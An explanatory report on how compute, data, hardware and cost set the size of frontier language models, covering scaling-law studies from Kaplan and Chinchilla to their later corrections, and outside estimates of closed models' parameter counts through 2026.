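# Is the size of frontier AI models near an optimum? How compute, data, hardware and cost set it

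## What model size means, and three senses of "optimum"

A large language model is a program that predicts text. It works on tokens, which are short pieces of text, often a word or part of a word. At each point in a passage, it gives every possible next token a probability. It calculates these probabilities by turning the text into numbers and combining them with other numbers stored in the model, through a very long series of multiplications and additions. The stored numbers are called parameters, and training adjusts them. A model's size is its number of parameters. Outside estimates for the largest models of 2026 range from one trillion to about ten trillion.

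Larger models tend to predict better, but they cost more to train, store and run. Their present size could be "about right" in several senses, and people often mistake an answer about one for an answer about another. Separating these senses takes a few definitions and one calculation.

### Training, use, and the parameters that do the work

Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over trillions of tokens of text and code and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. Pretraining loss measures how badly the model then predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems in mathematics, coding and other subjects, and training makes the kinds of attempt that succeeded more likely. Using the model after release is called inference, and it leaves the parameters unchanged.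 The model processes the user's whole input at once (prefill), then produces its output one token at a time (decode).

In a dense model, every parameter takes part in processing every token. Many large models instead use a mixture of experts. Each layer contains a set of sub-networks, called experts, and a small router that sends each token through only a few of them. Such a model has two sizes, its total parameter count and its active parameter count, which includes only the parameters that process a given token.

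OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives enough detail to calculate the active parameters of a small model. The model gpt-oss-20b has 20.9 billion parameters, of which 19.1 billion are in the experts. Each layer has 32 experts and the router picks 4, so each token uses one-eighth of the expert parameters, about 2.4 billion. Every token also uses 0.6 billion parameters in attention, the part of the model that relates a token to earlier ones, and another 0.6 billion that turn the result into probabilities. That makes 3.6 billion active parameters and a sparsity ratio (total divided by active) of about 5.8. The ratio is below 8 because the parameters outside the experts are active for every token.

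The larger model in the same release, gpt-oss-120b, activates 4 of its 128 experts. It has 5.6 times the total parameters of the smaller model but only 1.4 times the active parameters. A model of this kind therefore has no single size, and its total and active parameter counts affect different costs.

### Six operations to train, two to use

The amount of computation a model needs depends on how many active parameters it has. Computation is measured in FLOPs, each of which is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a decimal point. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models* counts a multiplication joined to an addition as two FLOPs. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, explains in an appendix that each active parameter contributes one such pair when a token passes through the model. Running a model therefore takes about 2 FLOPs per active parameter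 per token.

Training takes three times as much computation as the forward pass alone. After the forward pass, the training program works backwards through the model and does two more calculations of the same size for every block of parameters. One finds how the loss would change with those parameters, and the other finds how it would change with the block's inputs, which the program needs to continue to the previous layer. *All the Transformer Math You Need to Know*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, derives the total of 6 operations per parameter per token, 2 forward and 4 backward. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) used the same rule to estimate training compute.

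*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) describes Chinchilla, a dense model with 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. By the rule, training it took 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or 5.9 × 10²³, operations. This is close to the 5.76 × 10²³ that the paper gives for Gopher, an earlier model whose compute budget Chinchilla was meant to match. Using Chinchilla takes 2 × 70 billion, or 140 billion, operations per token. By the same arithmetic, the total compute for using any model equals the compute for pretraining it once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on, which for Chinchilla is 4.2 trillion.

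The rule is an approximation that leaves out the work of comparing each token with the earlier ones. This work took less than 10 per cent of the compute for most models of GPT-3's time, but it grows with the length of the text. According to How To Scale Your Model, it equals all the other work at roughly 64,000 tokens for a model about 8,000 numbers wide. The rule is also inexact for reinforcement learning. Reiner Pope, who runs the chip company MatX, told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that reinforcement learning takes between 2 and 6 operations per active parameter per token, since the model must generate every attempt but the developer need not train on all of them.

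The memory a model needs depends on its total parameters instead. AI chips keep the model in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the fast memory beside the processor, where even idle experts take up space. HBM also holds the KV cache, a stored record of earlier tokens that the model rereads to produce each new one. Each conversation needs its own cache, which grows as the conversation gets longer.

No single chip can hold a model of several trillion parameters, so developers spread it over a scale-up system, a group of chips joined by links fast enough for them to act as one. The LessWrong post *Musings on reported cost of compute, Oct 2025* (2025) puts the HBM of an eight-chip Nvidia server at 0.64 to 1.44 terabytes and that of a newer 72-chip rack at 14 to 20 terabytes. At four bits per parameter, a common compressed format, ten trillion parameters take up 5 terabytes, which fits easily in the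 rack but not in the server. Developers can also connect several scale-up systems in a pipeline, with each holding some of the layers. Pope summarized the limits by saying that compute cost limits active parameters and the scale-up system limits total parameters. But Pope went on to say that a pipeline can get around the memory shortage, and that the larger system's real advantage is the speed at which its chips can read the parameters together.

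### Three questions about the best size

The **compute-optimal size** is the model size that gives the lowest loss for a fixed training compute budget. Training compute is roughly 6 times active parameters times tokens, so a developer with a fixed budget who doubles the parameters must halve the tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues fixed nine budgets and trained models of many sizes at each. At every budget, loss fell as model size increased, reached a minimum, and then rose. Models below the optimal size had too few parameters to make good use of their many tokens, and models above it were trained on too little text.

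Gopher, with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens, was much too large for its compute budget. Chinchilla, a quarter of the size and trained on the same budget, beat it across a wide range of tests. But 280 billion parameters could be the right size for a larger budget, because the compute-optimal size grows with the amount of compute.

**Which size gives a required quality at the lowest total cost of training and use?** The valley leaves out the computation needed to run the model after training. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) fixes the loss a developer wants to reach and looks for the size that reaches it with the fewest operations over the model's whole life. It counts 6 operations per parameter for each training token and 2 for each token processed in use.

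In one of their cases, a developer plans a compute-optimal model of 13 billion parameters and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens in use. A model of 7 billion parameters can match its performance if it trains on more text. Use then takes 2.8 × 10²² operations instead of 5.2 × 10²². The extra training offsets part of this saving, but the total for training and use still falls by 1.7 × 10²² operations, or 17 per cent. The smaller model is overtrained, meaning that it is below the compute-optimal size for its training budget and has more training tokens per parameter.

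This optimum depends on demand and required quality, which experiments on loss can't determine. The developer has to guess the demand before training starts. Sardana and colleagues assume that two models with equal loss attract equal demand, but they note that the smaller one may attract more because it answers faster. Someone also has to choose the required quality, and a higher requirement calls for a larger model.

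*A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) models a monopolist that chooses the number of parameters, training tokens and tokens sold to maximize profit. The price per token rises with model quality, usually with diminishing returns. Computing takes 6 operations per parameter for each training token and 2 for each token sold, and its cost is that total divided by the number of operations a dollar buys. Quality keeps rising as parameters and data grow together, but there is a most profitable size because the extra quality eventually earns less than it costs. When data is plentiful, that size grows almost in proportion to the number of operations a dollar buys. When data is the limit, it grows with the data supply instead.

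For simplicity, Hao and Merrill's theory assumes that neither parameters nor data can substitute for the other, so overtraining is never worthwhile, however heavily the model is used. Sardana and colleagues' savings come from exactly that substitution. Hao and Merrill's theory is therefore more useful for explaining why a best size exists and what changes it than for estimating that size.

**Is there a size beyond which more parameters stop helping at any budget?** Such a size would be an optimum in a much stronger sense, because neither cheaper chips nor more data could raise it. The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to their results has no such limit. It predicts a model's error by adding a constant, which represents the unpredictability of text itself, to one term that shrinks as the number of parameters grows and another that shrinks as the number of training tokens grows. Adding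 parameters therefore always reduces the predicted error, though each one reduces it by less than the one before.

That is weaker evidence than it looks. They chose the shape of the formula before fitting it, and a formula of that shape can only go down as parameters are added, so it could not have shown a reversal whatever the data. Their runs also stopped at about 16 billion parameters, and today's largest models are estimated to have hundreds of times more in total. The curve gives no sign of a ceiling, but direct evidence is needed to tell whether gains continue at present sizes, on real tasks as well as on loss.

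These questions are easy to confuse. *Frontier language models have become much smaller* (Erdil, 2024) estimated that the leading models of late 2024 were about a tenth of the size of GPT-4, from early 2023. This doesn't show that the industry had hit a ceiling, because none of Erdil's explanations implies that a larger model would have been worse. Demand had grown sharply, which favoured models that were cheap to use. Developers had followed Hoffmann and colleagues in using fewer parameters and more data. They were also generating far more tokens per answer, as models began to reason at length, and more synthetic text to train on. People make the opposite mistake just as often, assuming that if larger models still gain, someone should build one.

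### The claim and its rival

This report tests the claim that budgets and hardware determine present model sizes, and that no known ceiling does. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031* (Nesov, 2026) gives the most detailed version. Nesov starts from the training compute that a leading company could probably gather in a given year, works out the compute-optimal number of active parameters, and multiplies by a sparsity ratio to get the total. He then checks that the serving hardware of the time could hold such a model and run it at a tolerable speed. For 2026 this yields about 10 trillion total parameters, an estimate based on other estimates, since the companies disclose neither the compute nor the size. In this account developers do aim at an optimum, the compute-optimal size, which keeps changing with the budget.

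The rival view is that models are already near the size that delivers the quality customers will pay for at the lowest cost. Erdil argued in 2024 that the hardware of the day could serve a model of 100 trillion parameters at perhaps $3,000 per million output tokens and 10 to 20 tokens per second. Erdil thought that price was close to the cost of hiring a person for the same task. On this argument, most customers would do better with a model of 1 to 10 trillion parameters that uses more tokens for reasoning. Erdil called this speculation and advised against giving it much weight.

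Like Nesov, Erdil expected better hardware to raise the optimal model size, so growth from one generation of chips to the next can't show which of them is right. They disagree about what a developer would do with ten times the training budget and the same chips for serving the model. If Nesov is right, the developer would usually train a bigger model, up to the size the machines can hold. On Erdil's argument, the developer would spend the money mainly on more training tokens, more reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, and keep the model roughly the same size.

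## How large frontier models are, and how outsiders estimate it

Most leading developers stopped publishing the sizes of their models around 2023. Judging whether those sizes are near an optimum therefore requires outside estimates, which differ by a factor of six for some models. The exceptions are open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and count, and the Grok models, whose sizes Elon Musk has stated.

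### A rise, a fall and another rise

OpenAI's first GPT model had 117 million parameters. GPT-3, two years later, had 175 billion, about 1,500 times as many. GPT-4, released in March 2023, reportedly had 1.8 trillion, though OpenAI did not publish the number. Erdil calculated that, at that pace, the leading models of December 2024 should have had close to 10 trillion parameters, but estimated that OpenAI's GPT-4o had only about 200 billion and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the other leader, about 400 billion.

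Open-weight models made these low estimates believable. Meta's Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, and Mistral Large 2, with 123 billion, both outscored the original GPT-4 on a combined index of many benchmarks. GPT-4o's true size is unknown, but by 2024 a developer no longer needed 1.8 trillion parameters to match GPT-4 on those benchmarks.

The fall in model size was brief. Grok 3, which Musk later put at 3 trillion parameters, came out in February 2025. Chang (2026), in *Zhipu, DeepSeek push China’s trillion-parameter AI frontier amid US clampdown*, reports that Alibaba passed a trillion that September with Qwen3-Max-Preview and that DeepSeek did so in April 2026 with V4. Thompson (2026), who keeps a public table of model sizes, lists DeepSeek V4 Pro at 1.6 trillion total and 49 billion active parameters. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot also released in April 2026, has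 1 trillion total and 32 billion active.

Those counts give sparsity ratios of about 33 and 31. DeepSeek V4 Pro has nine times as many parameters as GPT-3, which was dense, but uses fewer than a third as many per token. So the return to great size among these open-weight models has raised only their total parameter counts above 2020 levels.

### Musk's figures for Grok

Musk, whose company xAI makes Grok, said in November 2025 that Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters and that Grok 3 and Grok 4 shared a base model of 3 trillion. In April 2026 he said xAI's Colossus II cluster was training seven models at once, including one with 6 trillion parameters and another with 10 trillion, but did not say which would become Grok 5. xAI had planned to release Grok 5 in the first quarter of 2026. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*Grok 5，究竟能有多强？*, 2026), it was still unreleased on 7 December,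 and several versions of Grok 4.8 were still in beta testing.

An announcement from June 2026 is hard to fit into this sequence. xAI had finished training V9-Medium, a model with 1.5 trillion parameters, which Tech Times' *Musk's Big AI Week* (2026) described as about three times the size of the production model at the time. That implies the production model had roughly 500 billion parameters, the size Musk has reportedly given for Grok 4.20. Grok 4 had supposedly had 3 trillion a year earlier. V9-Medium then became the base of Grok 4.5, according to Free Press Journal's *Grok 4.5 Enters Private Beta At SpaceX & Tesla*.

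xAI most likely replaced its 3-trillion-parameter model with one about a sixth of the size and then started scaling up again. Some of the figures may also be imprecise or refer to different things, and xAI has not released the weights that would settle it. xAI thought models with 6 and 10 trillion parameters were worth trying, but they are still in training, so it is not yet clear whether the company will find them worth selling.

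### Estimating from price and speed

The oldest method described here for estimating a closed model's size uses its speed and price, which customers can see. To produce each token, the chips must read the model's active parameters from memory, so on the same hardware a smaller model is faster and cheaper to run. In late 2024 OpenAI served GPT-4o at 100 to 150 tokens per second and charged $10 per million output tokens. GPT-4 Turbo ran at about 55 tokens per second at most and cost $30, and the original GPT-4 cost $60.

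Prices and speeds like these can rank the models by size but can't show how large each one is. To estimate that, Erdil used a model of serving costs built at the research organisation Epoch AI. It assumed that an Nvidia H200 chip costs $3 an hour, and it calculated the combinations of price and speed that GPT-4, and hypothetical smaller copies of it, could reach. A copy about one-eighth the size of GPT-4, or roughly 200 billion parameters, matched the price and speed OpenAI was offering. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was slower, at about 60 tokens per second, and cost $15. At that speed and price, a very well-tuned system might have served even the original GPT-4 without a loss. Erdil assumed that Anthropic was making a healthy profit, concluded that the model must be well below GPT-4's size, and guessed 400 billion parameters.

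Erdil warned that the GPT-4o figure could easily be wrong by a factor of two. The uncertainty is probably larger for total parameters. The profit margin is a guess, and the baseline of 1.8 trillion parameters for GPT-4 is only a reported number. The estimate also assumes that GPT-4o uses the same share of its parameters per token as GPT-4. Speed depends mostly on how many parameters the chips read per token, so a sparser model could have matched GPT-4o's speed with many more parameters in total.

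Thompson combines price with benchmark scores, the chips a company owns, comparison with open-weight models, and private information from the laboratories. Thompson's estimate of 2 trillion parameters means 1 to 3 trillion, and possibly 4. The best evidence for this approach is that Thompson estimated Grok 3 and Grok 4 at 3 trillion each, months before Musk gave the same number. This counts as only one success because the two models share a base, which xAI had already disclosed.

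### Estimating from what a model knows

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, an April 2026 paper by Bojie Li, chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, estimates a model's size by testing it on obscure facts. A procedure can be rewritten in a shorter form, but a fact such as the founding year of a minor university follows no pattern, so the model has to store it. If the number of such facts a model can store is proportional to its number of parameters, its score on the test should reveal its size.

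Li wrote or collected 1,400 questions and used six "landmark" models of increasing size to sort them into seven tiers of 200. The questions range in difficulty from the capital of Portugal to the research field of a little-known computer scientist. A question belongs to the third tier, for example, if the third model answers it and the second doesn't. The seventh tier holds questions that none of them could answer. A correct answer scores 1, a refusal 0 and a wrong answer −1, and a model's overall score is the average of its seven tier averages.

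Li then fitted a straight line to the scores of 89 open-weight models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters:

score = 0.147 × log₁₀(total parameters in billions) + 0.132

The line explains 92 per cent of the variation in the scores. Solving it for size gives an estimate of a model's parameter count from its score. GPT-5.5 scored 0.719, so the rounded coefficients give (0.719 − 0.132) / 0.147 = 3.99, which corresponds to about 9.8 trillion parameters. Li's estimate is 9.7 trillion, with a 90 per cent interval from 3.2 to 28.7 trillion.

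That estimate is fragile because it is six times the size of the largest model used to fit the line. The line also relates the score to the logarithm of model size, so small errors in the score become large errors in the estimate. If GPT-5.5 had scored five percentage points lower, the same line would have given 4.5 trillion parameters.

Benjamin and Lawrence, in *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"* (2026), reran Li's code and found errors in the scores. The code raised any negative tier average to zero, although Li's paper says it doesn't. This mostly raised the scores of small models, which guess wrongly on hard questions where larger ones more often decline to answer. Without the adjustment, the average score of models below a billion parameters fell from about 0.05 to −0.39, while that of models above 500 billion fell only from 0.57 to 0.51. The corrected line relating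 score to size is much steeper, so a given lead in score over the open-weight models implies a smaller lead in size. Five percentage points now correspond to a factor of 1.5 in size, rather than 2.2.

Benjamin and Lawrence also removed 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong. Of the 345 questions about researchers, 86 used a name that several well-cited researchers share. One geography question expected "Greenland" as the location of Cape Simpson, but Alaska and Antarctica each have a Cape Simpson too. After both corrections, the estimate fell to about 1.5 trillion for GPT-5.5 and about 1.1 trillion for Claude Opus 4.7. The fit, which explained 82 per cent of the variation before the questions were removed, also became looser. Benjamin and Lawrence present the 1.5 trillion figure as a sign of how far the estimate moves when someone changes reasonable details of the method, not as the model's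 true size.

| Model | Li's original estimate (90% interval), trillions | Another figure for the same model, trillions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.67 (0.22–2.0) | 1.8, reported |
| GPT-4o | 0.72 (0.24–2.1) | 0.2, Erdil |
| Grok 3 | 2.1 (0.7–6.3) | 3, Musk |
| Grok 4 | 3.2 (1.1–9.4) | 3, Musk |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.0 (1.4–12.0) | 1.1, Benjamin and Lawrence |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.7 (3.2–28.7) | 1.5, Benjamin and Lawrence |

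Grok 3 and Grok 4 give a rough measure of the noise in Li's estimates. If Musk is right that the two models share a base, they have the same number of parameters, yet their estimates differ by half. The estimates also change when a model reasons before it answers, even though its size stays the same. Li's method gave Claude Opus 4.6 2.4 trillion parameters without reasoning and 5.3 trillion with it. The corrections reduced that gap to a factor of 1.2 but left a nearly fourfold gap for Grok 4.20.

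The general idea held up better than the headline numbers when checked. Recall of obscure facts rises steadily with the logarithm of size, and it follows total parameters more closely than active ones. A sparse model with 600 billion total parameters recalls about as many obscure facts as a dense model of the same size. Between 2023 and April 2026, models of a given size became much better at mathematics and coding tests, but their recall did not improve. Better training methods have so far not reduced the number of parameters needed to store facts.

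That last result seems inconsistent with the supposed fall in model size in 2024. GPT-4 and GPT-4o have nearly the same score on Li's quiz, 54.8 and 55.3 per cent. If recall depends on total parameters and hasn't become more efficient, GPT-4o should be about as large as GPT-4, not a ninth of its size. The discrepancy may arise because GPT-4 trained on too little text to fill its parameters with facts, or because GPT-4o is much sparser than Erdil's calculation allows. The size of the fall is less settled than people often suggest, because the estimate rests largely on the price-and-speed method and the recall method doesn't confirm it.

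### Estimating from compute and chips

A third method reasons from what the developer had to work with. With C for training compute, N for active parameters and r for training tokens per active parameter, the six-operations rule becomes C = 6rN², and so

N = √(C / 6r)

Vladimir Nesov, who uses this kind of reasoning to forecast model sizes, assumed that pretraining Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.x models took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, at 120 tokens per active parameter. The formula gives 645 billion active parameters, which Nesov rounded to 650 billion. Nesov also assumed a sparsity ratio of 8, which would bring the total to 5.2 trillion parameters.

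Because N depends on the square root of C, a fourfold error in compute causes only a twofold error in N. Using Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter instead of 120 would make the estimate 2.4 times as large. The total also scales directly with the sparsity ratio. People report a ratio of about 8 for GPT-4, while the open-weight models of 2026 have ratios above 30, so the same active count could mean a total four times as large.

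Some estimates start from the serving hardware instead of compute. A commenter on the LessWrong post *My picture of the present in AI* guessed that OpenAI had designed a model code-named Spud for Nvidia's 72-chip racks, and put it at 6 to 7 trillion total parameters. The commenter guessed 10 trillion for Anthropic's Mythos, because Google's newest chips offer more room. The commenter thought the Nvidia racks could take a model of 12 to 15 trillion parameters if each were stored in four bits, but considered that too sudden a jump after GPT-5. Estimates like these give the model size that would be convenient for the hardware. Because they assume that hardware sets model size, they can't be evidence that it does.

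By the spring of 2026, several of these methods seemed to agree on the size of Claude Opus. Thompson estimated about 5 trillion parameters, Li estimated 5.3 trillion for version 4.6, and Nesov's assumptions implied 5.2 trillion. Thompson took agreement between methods as a reason for more confidence. Corrections to Li's method then lowered its estimate for the next version to 1.1 trillion, and in December Anthropic published a number that undercut Nesov's estimate.

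### Anthropic's disclosure and the revision that followed

On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's pretraining loss curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, an article on how developers might agree to slow down. Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new performance records, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). According to backslashN, in a LessWrong discussion (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026), the figure covers reinforcement learning as well as pretraining, and many of the models used considerably less.

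The writer Ethan Mollick reported that Anthropic had told him Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 10²⁶ FLOP model and had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train (quoted in Willison, 2025). Anthropic also told him that future models would be much bigger.

The disclosure only loosely limits active parameters. A model that used the full 10²⁶ operations for compute-optimal pretraining would have about 530 billion active parameters at 60 tokens per active parameter, or about 910 billion at 20. The disclosure barely limits total parameters. DeepSeek V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion, though by Thompson's count of its training tokens, its pretraining took only about 10²⁵ operations.

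Nesov replied to backslashN the next day and cut the estimate for Opus 4.x from 650 to about 450 billion active parameters. Nesov calculated that if the model had used 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations, a quarter of the compute previously assumed, and 120 tokens per parameter, it would have about 320 billion active parameters, half the earlier estimate. But the estimate also has to fit Anthropic's prices and the profit margins Nesov believed it earned. A model that small would be very cheap to run, so it would fit those margins only if Anthropic's chips were working at about 30 per cent of their capacity, not the 60 to 70 per cent Nesov had assumed.

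As a compromise, Nesov assumed that the chips worked at about 40 per cent of capacity and that the model was trained on 60 tokens per active parameter. The formula then gives 456 billion active parameters. Nesov had also come to think that Anthropic trained in 16-bit numbers, which take longer to process than 8-bit ones, so the same chips would have completed fewer operations. At the old sparsity ratio, the implied total falls from 5.2 to 3.6 trillion parameters.

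The revision is sensible, but it exposes a weakness in the method. The assumed compute fell by a factor of four while the estimate fell by less than a third, because Nesov also changed three other assumptions. With so many adjustable assumptions, the method can fit almost any single disclosure. Nesov added that Anthropic probably keeps pretraining its models after their first version. If so, the compute-optimal formula applies to only one stage of a model's development, and later versions are the same size but have more training.

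Kaplan's statement covers "most" models, and the largest may be the exceptions. Nesov thought that Opus 5.5 and Anthropic's top models, Mythos and Fable, probably used more than 10²⁶ operations, and guessed 3 × 10²⁶ for Fable 5.0. Nesov now expects the larger model that Anthropic has postponed until January 2027 to use about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations, down from 6 × 10²⁷. If the number of tokens per parameter stays the same, a fourfold cut in compute halves the active parameters, so size forecasts based on compute have to come down too.

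Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is much higher, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations. Our World in Data notes that this is the highest figure in Epoch's database, which has no compute figure for about half of its 1,102 notable models, including many of the newest leading models. If all of that compute had gone into pretraining at 60 tokens per active parameter, GPT-6 Astra would have about 1.6 trillion active parameters. It would have fewer if some of the compute went to reinforcement learning or if it was trained on more tokens per parameter.

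If both numbers are right, two companies that compete for the same customers differ by a factor of more than nine in the compute behind many of their models, and perhaps by a factor of three in active parameters. That would be hard to reconcile with a single best size for the whole industry. But only one of the numbers comes from the developer. The other is an outside estimate, and Nesov's outside estimate for Opus was apparently at least three times too high.

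### What the fall and rise say about an optimum

Erdil's explanations for the fall in model size didn't imply a ceiling, and two months later xAI released a model with a stated 3 trillion parameters. This doesn't prove that bigger models are better. GPT-4o differed from GPT-4 in data, training methods and size, and the same is probably true of each generation since, so comparing them can't show how much the number of parameters contributed.

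xAI's model sizes are evidence against a fixed optimum. By Musk's figures, its models went from 3 trillion parameters to about 0.5 trillion and then up to 1.5 trillion in roughly sixteen months, while it was also training models of 6 and 10 trillion. xAI seems to choose a size for each product, given the chips and customers it has at the time. That is compatible with both Nesov's account and Erdil's.

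Outside estimates are also too imprecise to settle predictions about model size. In December 2024 Erdil gave an 80 per cent chance that most models of the next generation, which includes GPT-5, would have more parameters than GPT-4. GPT-4 reportedly has 1.8 trillion. Thompson estimates 3 trillion for GPT-5, while Li's original interval runs from 1.4 to 12.1 trillion, and Li's corrected method would probably give less. Two years after the forecast, nobody outside OpenAI can say whether GPT-5 is larger than GPT-4.

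## The best size for a fixed training budget

Outsiders can't measure the size of the leading models, but they can estimate the best size for a given amount of training compute. Researchers do this by training hundreds of much smaller models and extending the pattern they find to larger ones. This method has produced two famous answers that contradict each other, and knowing why they differ helps readers judge how far to trust the current one. Almost all of the experiments used dense models.

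### How a study finds the best size

Hoffmann and colleagues used nine budgets, ranging from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations. With 10²¹ operations, a model with 1 billion parameters can train on 167 billion tokens, but one with 10 billion parameters can train on only 17 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted a parabola to each budget's U-shaped curve of loss against size to find the curve's lowest point.

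Each budget therefore has one best size. On a graph with logarithmic axes, these points fall close to a straight line, so the best size grows as a power of compute, C^k, where k is the slope of the line. If k is 0.5, the best model for a hundred times the compute has ten times the parameters and trains on ten times the tokens. With a higher k, more of each increase in compute goes into parameters. A developer extends the line to the real model's budget to estimate its best size, because experimenting at that scale is far too expensive.

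Training usually follows a schedule that adjusts the parameters in large steps at first and smaller ones towards the end. A model does worse if its run stops before the steps have shrunk. Hoffmann and colleagues found that models did clearly worse when the schedule was more than 25 per cent longer than the run. They therefore matched each run's schedule to its length, which takes more compute than training one long run and reading off the loss along the way.

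### The answers of 2020 and 2022

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan et al.) gave the first widely used answer. Its models ranged from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, and most trained on the same long schedule, with about half a million tokens per step. Kaplan's team fitted formulas to the training curves and concluded that the best model size grows as C^0.73, where C is training compute. By this formula, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model more than five times as large on less than twice as many tokens.

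That advice influenced GPT-3 and several of its successors. In early 2022 three of the largest dense models had 175, 280 and 530 billion parameters, yet each had trained on only 270 to 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann and colleagues got a slope of 0.49 from their nine curves. In a second method, they trained models of a range of sizes, each for four different lengths, and noted which run had the lowest loss at each level of compute. This gave a slope of 0.50. In a third, they fitted one formula to the results of more than 400 runs and got 0.46. All three slopes mean that parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. By the second method, the best ratio stays close to 20 tokens per parameter from 1 billion to 1 trillion parameters.

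Because the exponents differ (0.73 and 0.50), the two rules' best sizes move further apart as the budget grows. At Gopher's budget of 5.76 × 10²³ operations, Kaplan's fit gives a best size of about 800 billion parameters, while Hoffmann and colleagues put it between 40 and 70 billion. At 10²¹ operations, Kaplan's rule gives 4.7 billion parameters and Hoffmann's gives 2.9 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model close to each of these sizes on that budget, and the smaller one finished with the lower loss.

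### Why the two studies disagreed

The training schedule turned out to explain very little of the difference between Kaplan's results and those of Hoffmann and colleagues. Hoffmann's team had reasonably blamed it because Kaplan's team used the same schedule for runs of every length, which made the shorter runs look worse than they needed to.

*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the 2020 result and then removed its peculiarities one at a time. It used more than 900 training runs, with models of 5 million to 901 million parameters. On a large set of web pages, the reproduction of the 2020 set-up gave a slope of 0.84.

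The first correction was to count the last layer, which turns the model's result into a probability for every possible token. Kaplan's team had left it out. The omission hardly matters in a large model, but in Porian and colleagues' smallest models it left roughly 90 per cent of the computation uncounted. Model size therefore seemed to grow faster than it really did. Counting the layer lowered the slope to 0.71.

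The second concerned warmup, the opening phase of training, when the step size rises from near zero. The 2020 study had used the same warmup for every model, about 1.6 billion tokens. A small model on a small budget should need only about that many tokens for its whole training run, so it needed extra tokens to get past the warmup. This inflated the best number of tokens at low budgets and made it seem to grow too slowly as budgets rose. With a warmup proportional to model size, the slope fell to 0.60.

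Porian and colleagues then gave each run a schedule of its own length, as Hoffmann and colleagues had recommended, but the slope moved only to 0.57. They closed the gap by tuning the step size, the number of tokens per step and one setting of the training algorithm separately for each model size. This brought the slope to 0.50, even though these runs never shrank their steps during training. The best ratio stayed between 14 and 16 tokens per parameter at every budget they tried, whereas it had ranged from 8 to 1,536 in the imitation of the 2020 set-up.

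Pearce and Song reached a similar conclusion, mostly by calculation, in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024). Kaplan's team had excluded embeddings, the tables that convert tokens into numbers, when counting both model size and compute. Pearce and Song used the loss formula from the 2022 study to simulate training curves for models of the sizes used in 2020, and left out the embeddings. The simulated data gave slopes of 0.74 to 0.78, although the formula itself has a slope of about 0.5. They then trained five tiny models and found a slope of 0.49 with embeddings counted and 0.74 without.

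The two explanations overlap but give different weight to the counting error, partly because they start from different numbers. Kaplan's raw slope was 0.88, or 0.73 after a correction for the number of tokens per step. Porian and colleagues set out to explain the raw figure, and Pearce and Song the corrected one. Both groups ended up at the 2022 answer and found that the schedule made little difference.

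"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (2020) listed settings that might have been poorly tuned. It also calculated that its trends would contradict one another at around 10²⁴ operations and a trillion parameters, so at least one had to stop holding before then. The errors that skewed its results come mainly from very small models and shrink as models grow. That is a reason to trust later studies more, since they count all parameters and operations and train larger models.

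### From a loss formula to a best size

The third method of Hoffmann and colleagues makes it possible to calculate the optimum instead of reading it off a graph. With N for parameters and D for training tokens, their loss formula is

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

The constant E represents the unpredictability of text, and the other two terms are the penalties for too few parameters and too few tokens. Researchers estimate the five constants from experiments.

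Training compute is C = 6ND, so with a fixed budget a model that is 1 per cent larger must train on about 1 per cent fewer tokens. The size penalty then falls by about a per cent of itself, and the data penalty rises by about b per cent of itself. Growing the model pays as long as the first change is bigger than the second. At the best size the two cancel:

a × A/N^a = b × B/D^b

Replacing D with C/6N and solving for N gives

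N = (aA / bB)^(1/(a+b)) × (C/6)^(b/(a+b))

The first factor is a constant, so the best size grows in proportion to compute raised to the power b/(a+b). If a and b are equal, that power is one half, and the best ratio of tokens to parameters is the same at every compute budget.

The constants published in 2022 implied about 70 tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale, although its designers had used 20, which their other two methods supported. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points by measuring the position and colour of each dot in a figure from the 2022 paper, then fitted the formula again.

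Besiroglu and colleagues traced the puzzle to two mistakes. The fitting program averaged the errors over the runs instead of adding them up, so it stopped before it found the best constants. A lead author on the 2022 paper later confirmed this first mistake. The paper also rounded b from 0.2849 to 0.28, which changes the data penalty by about 13 per cent for a training set of 100 billion tokens. Besiroglu and colleagues were suspicious partly because the published uncertainty was so small. They calculated that estimating the slope that precisely would have taken about 600,000 training runs.

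The corrected constants are E = 1.817, A = 482, B = 2,085, a = 0.348 and b = 0.366. The slope becomes 0.51, with a standard error of about 0.02, and the ratio at Chinchilla's scale is near 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods. At 10²⁶ operations, the correction raises the best size from about 420 billion parameters to about 1 trillion.

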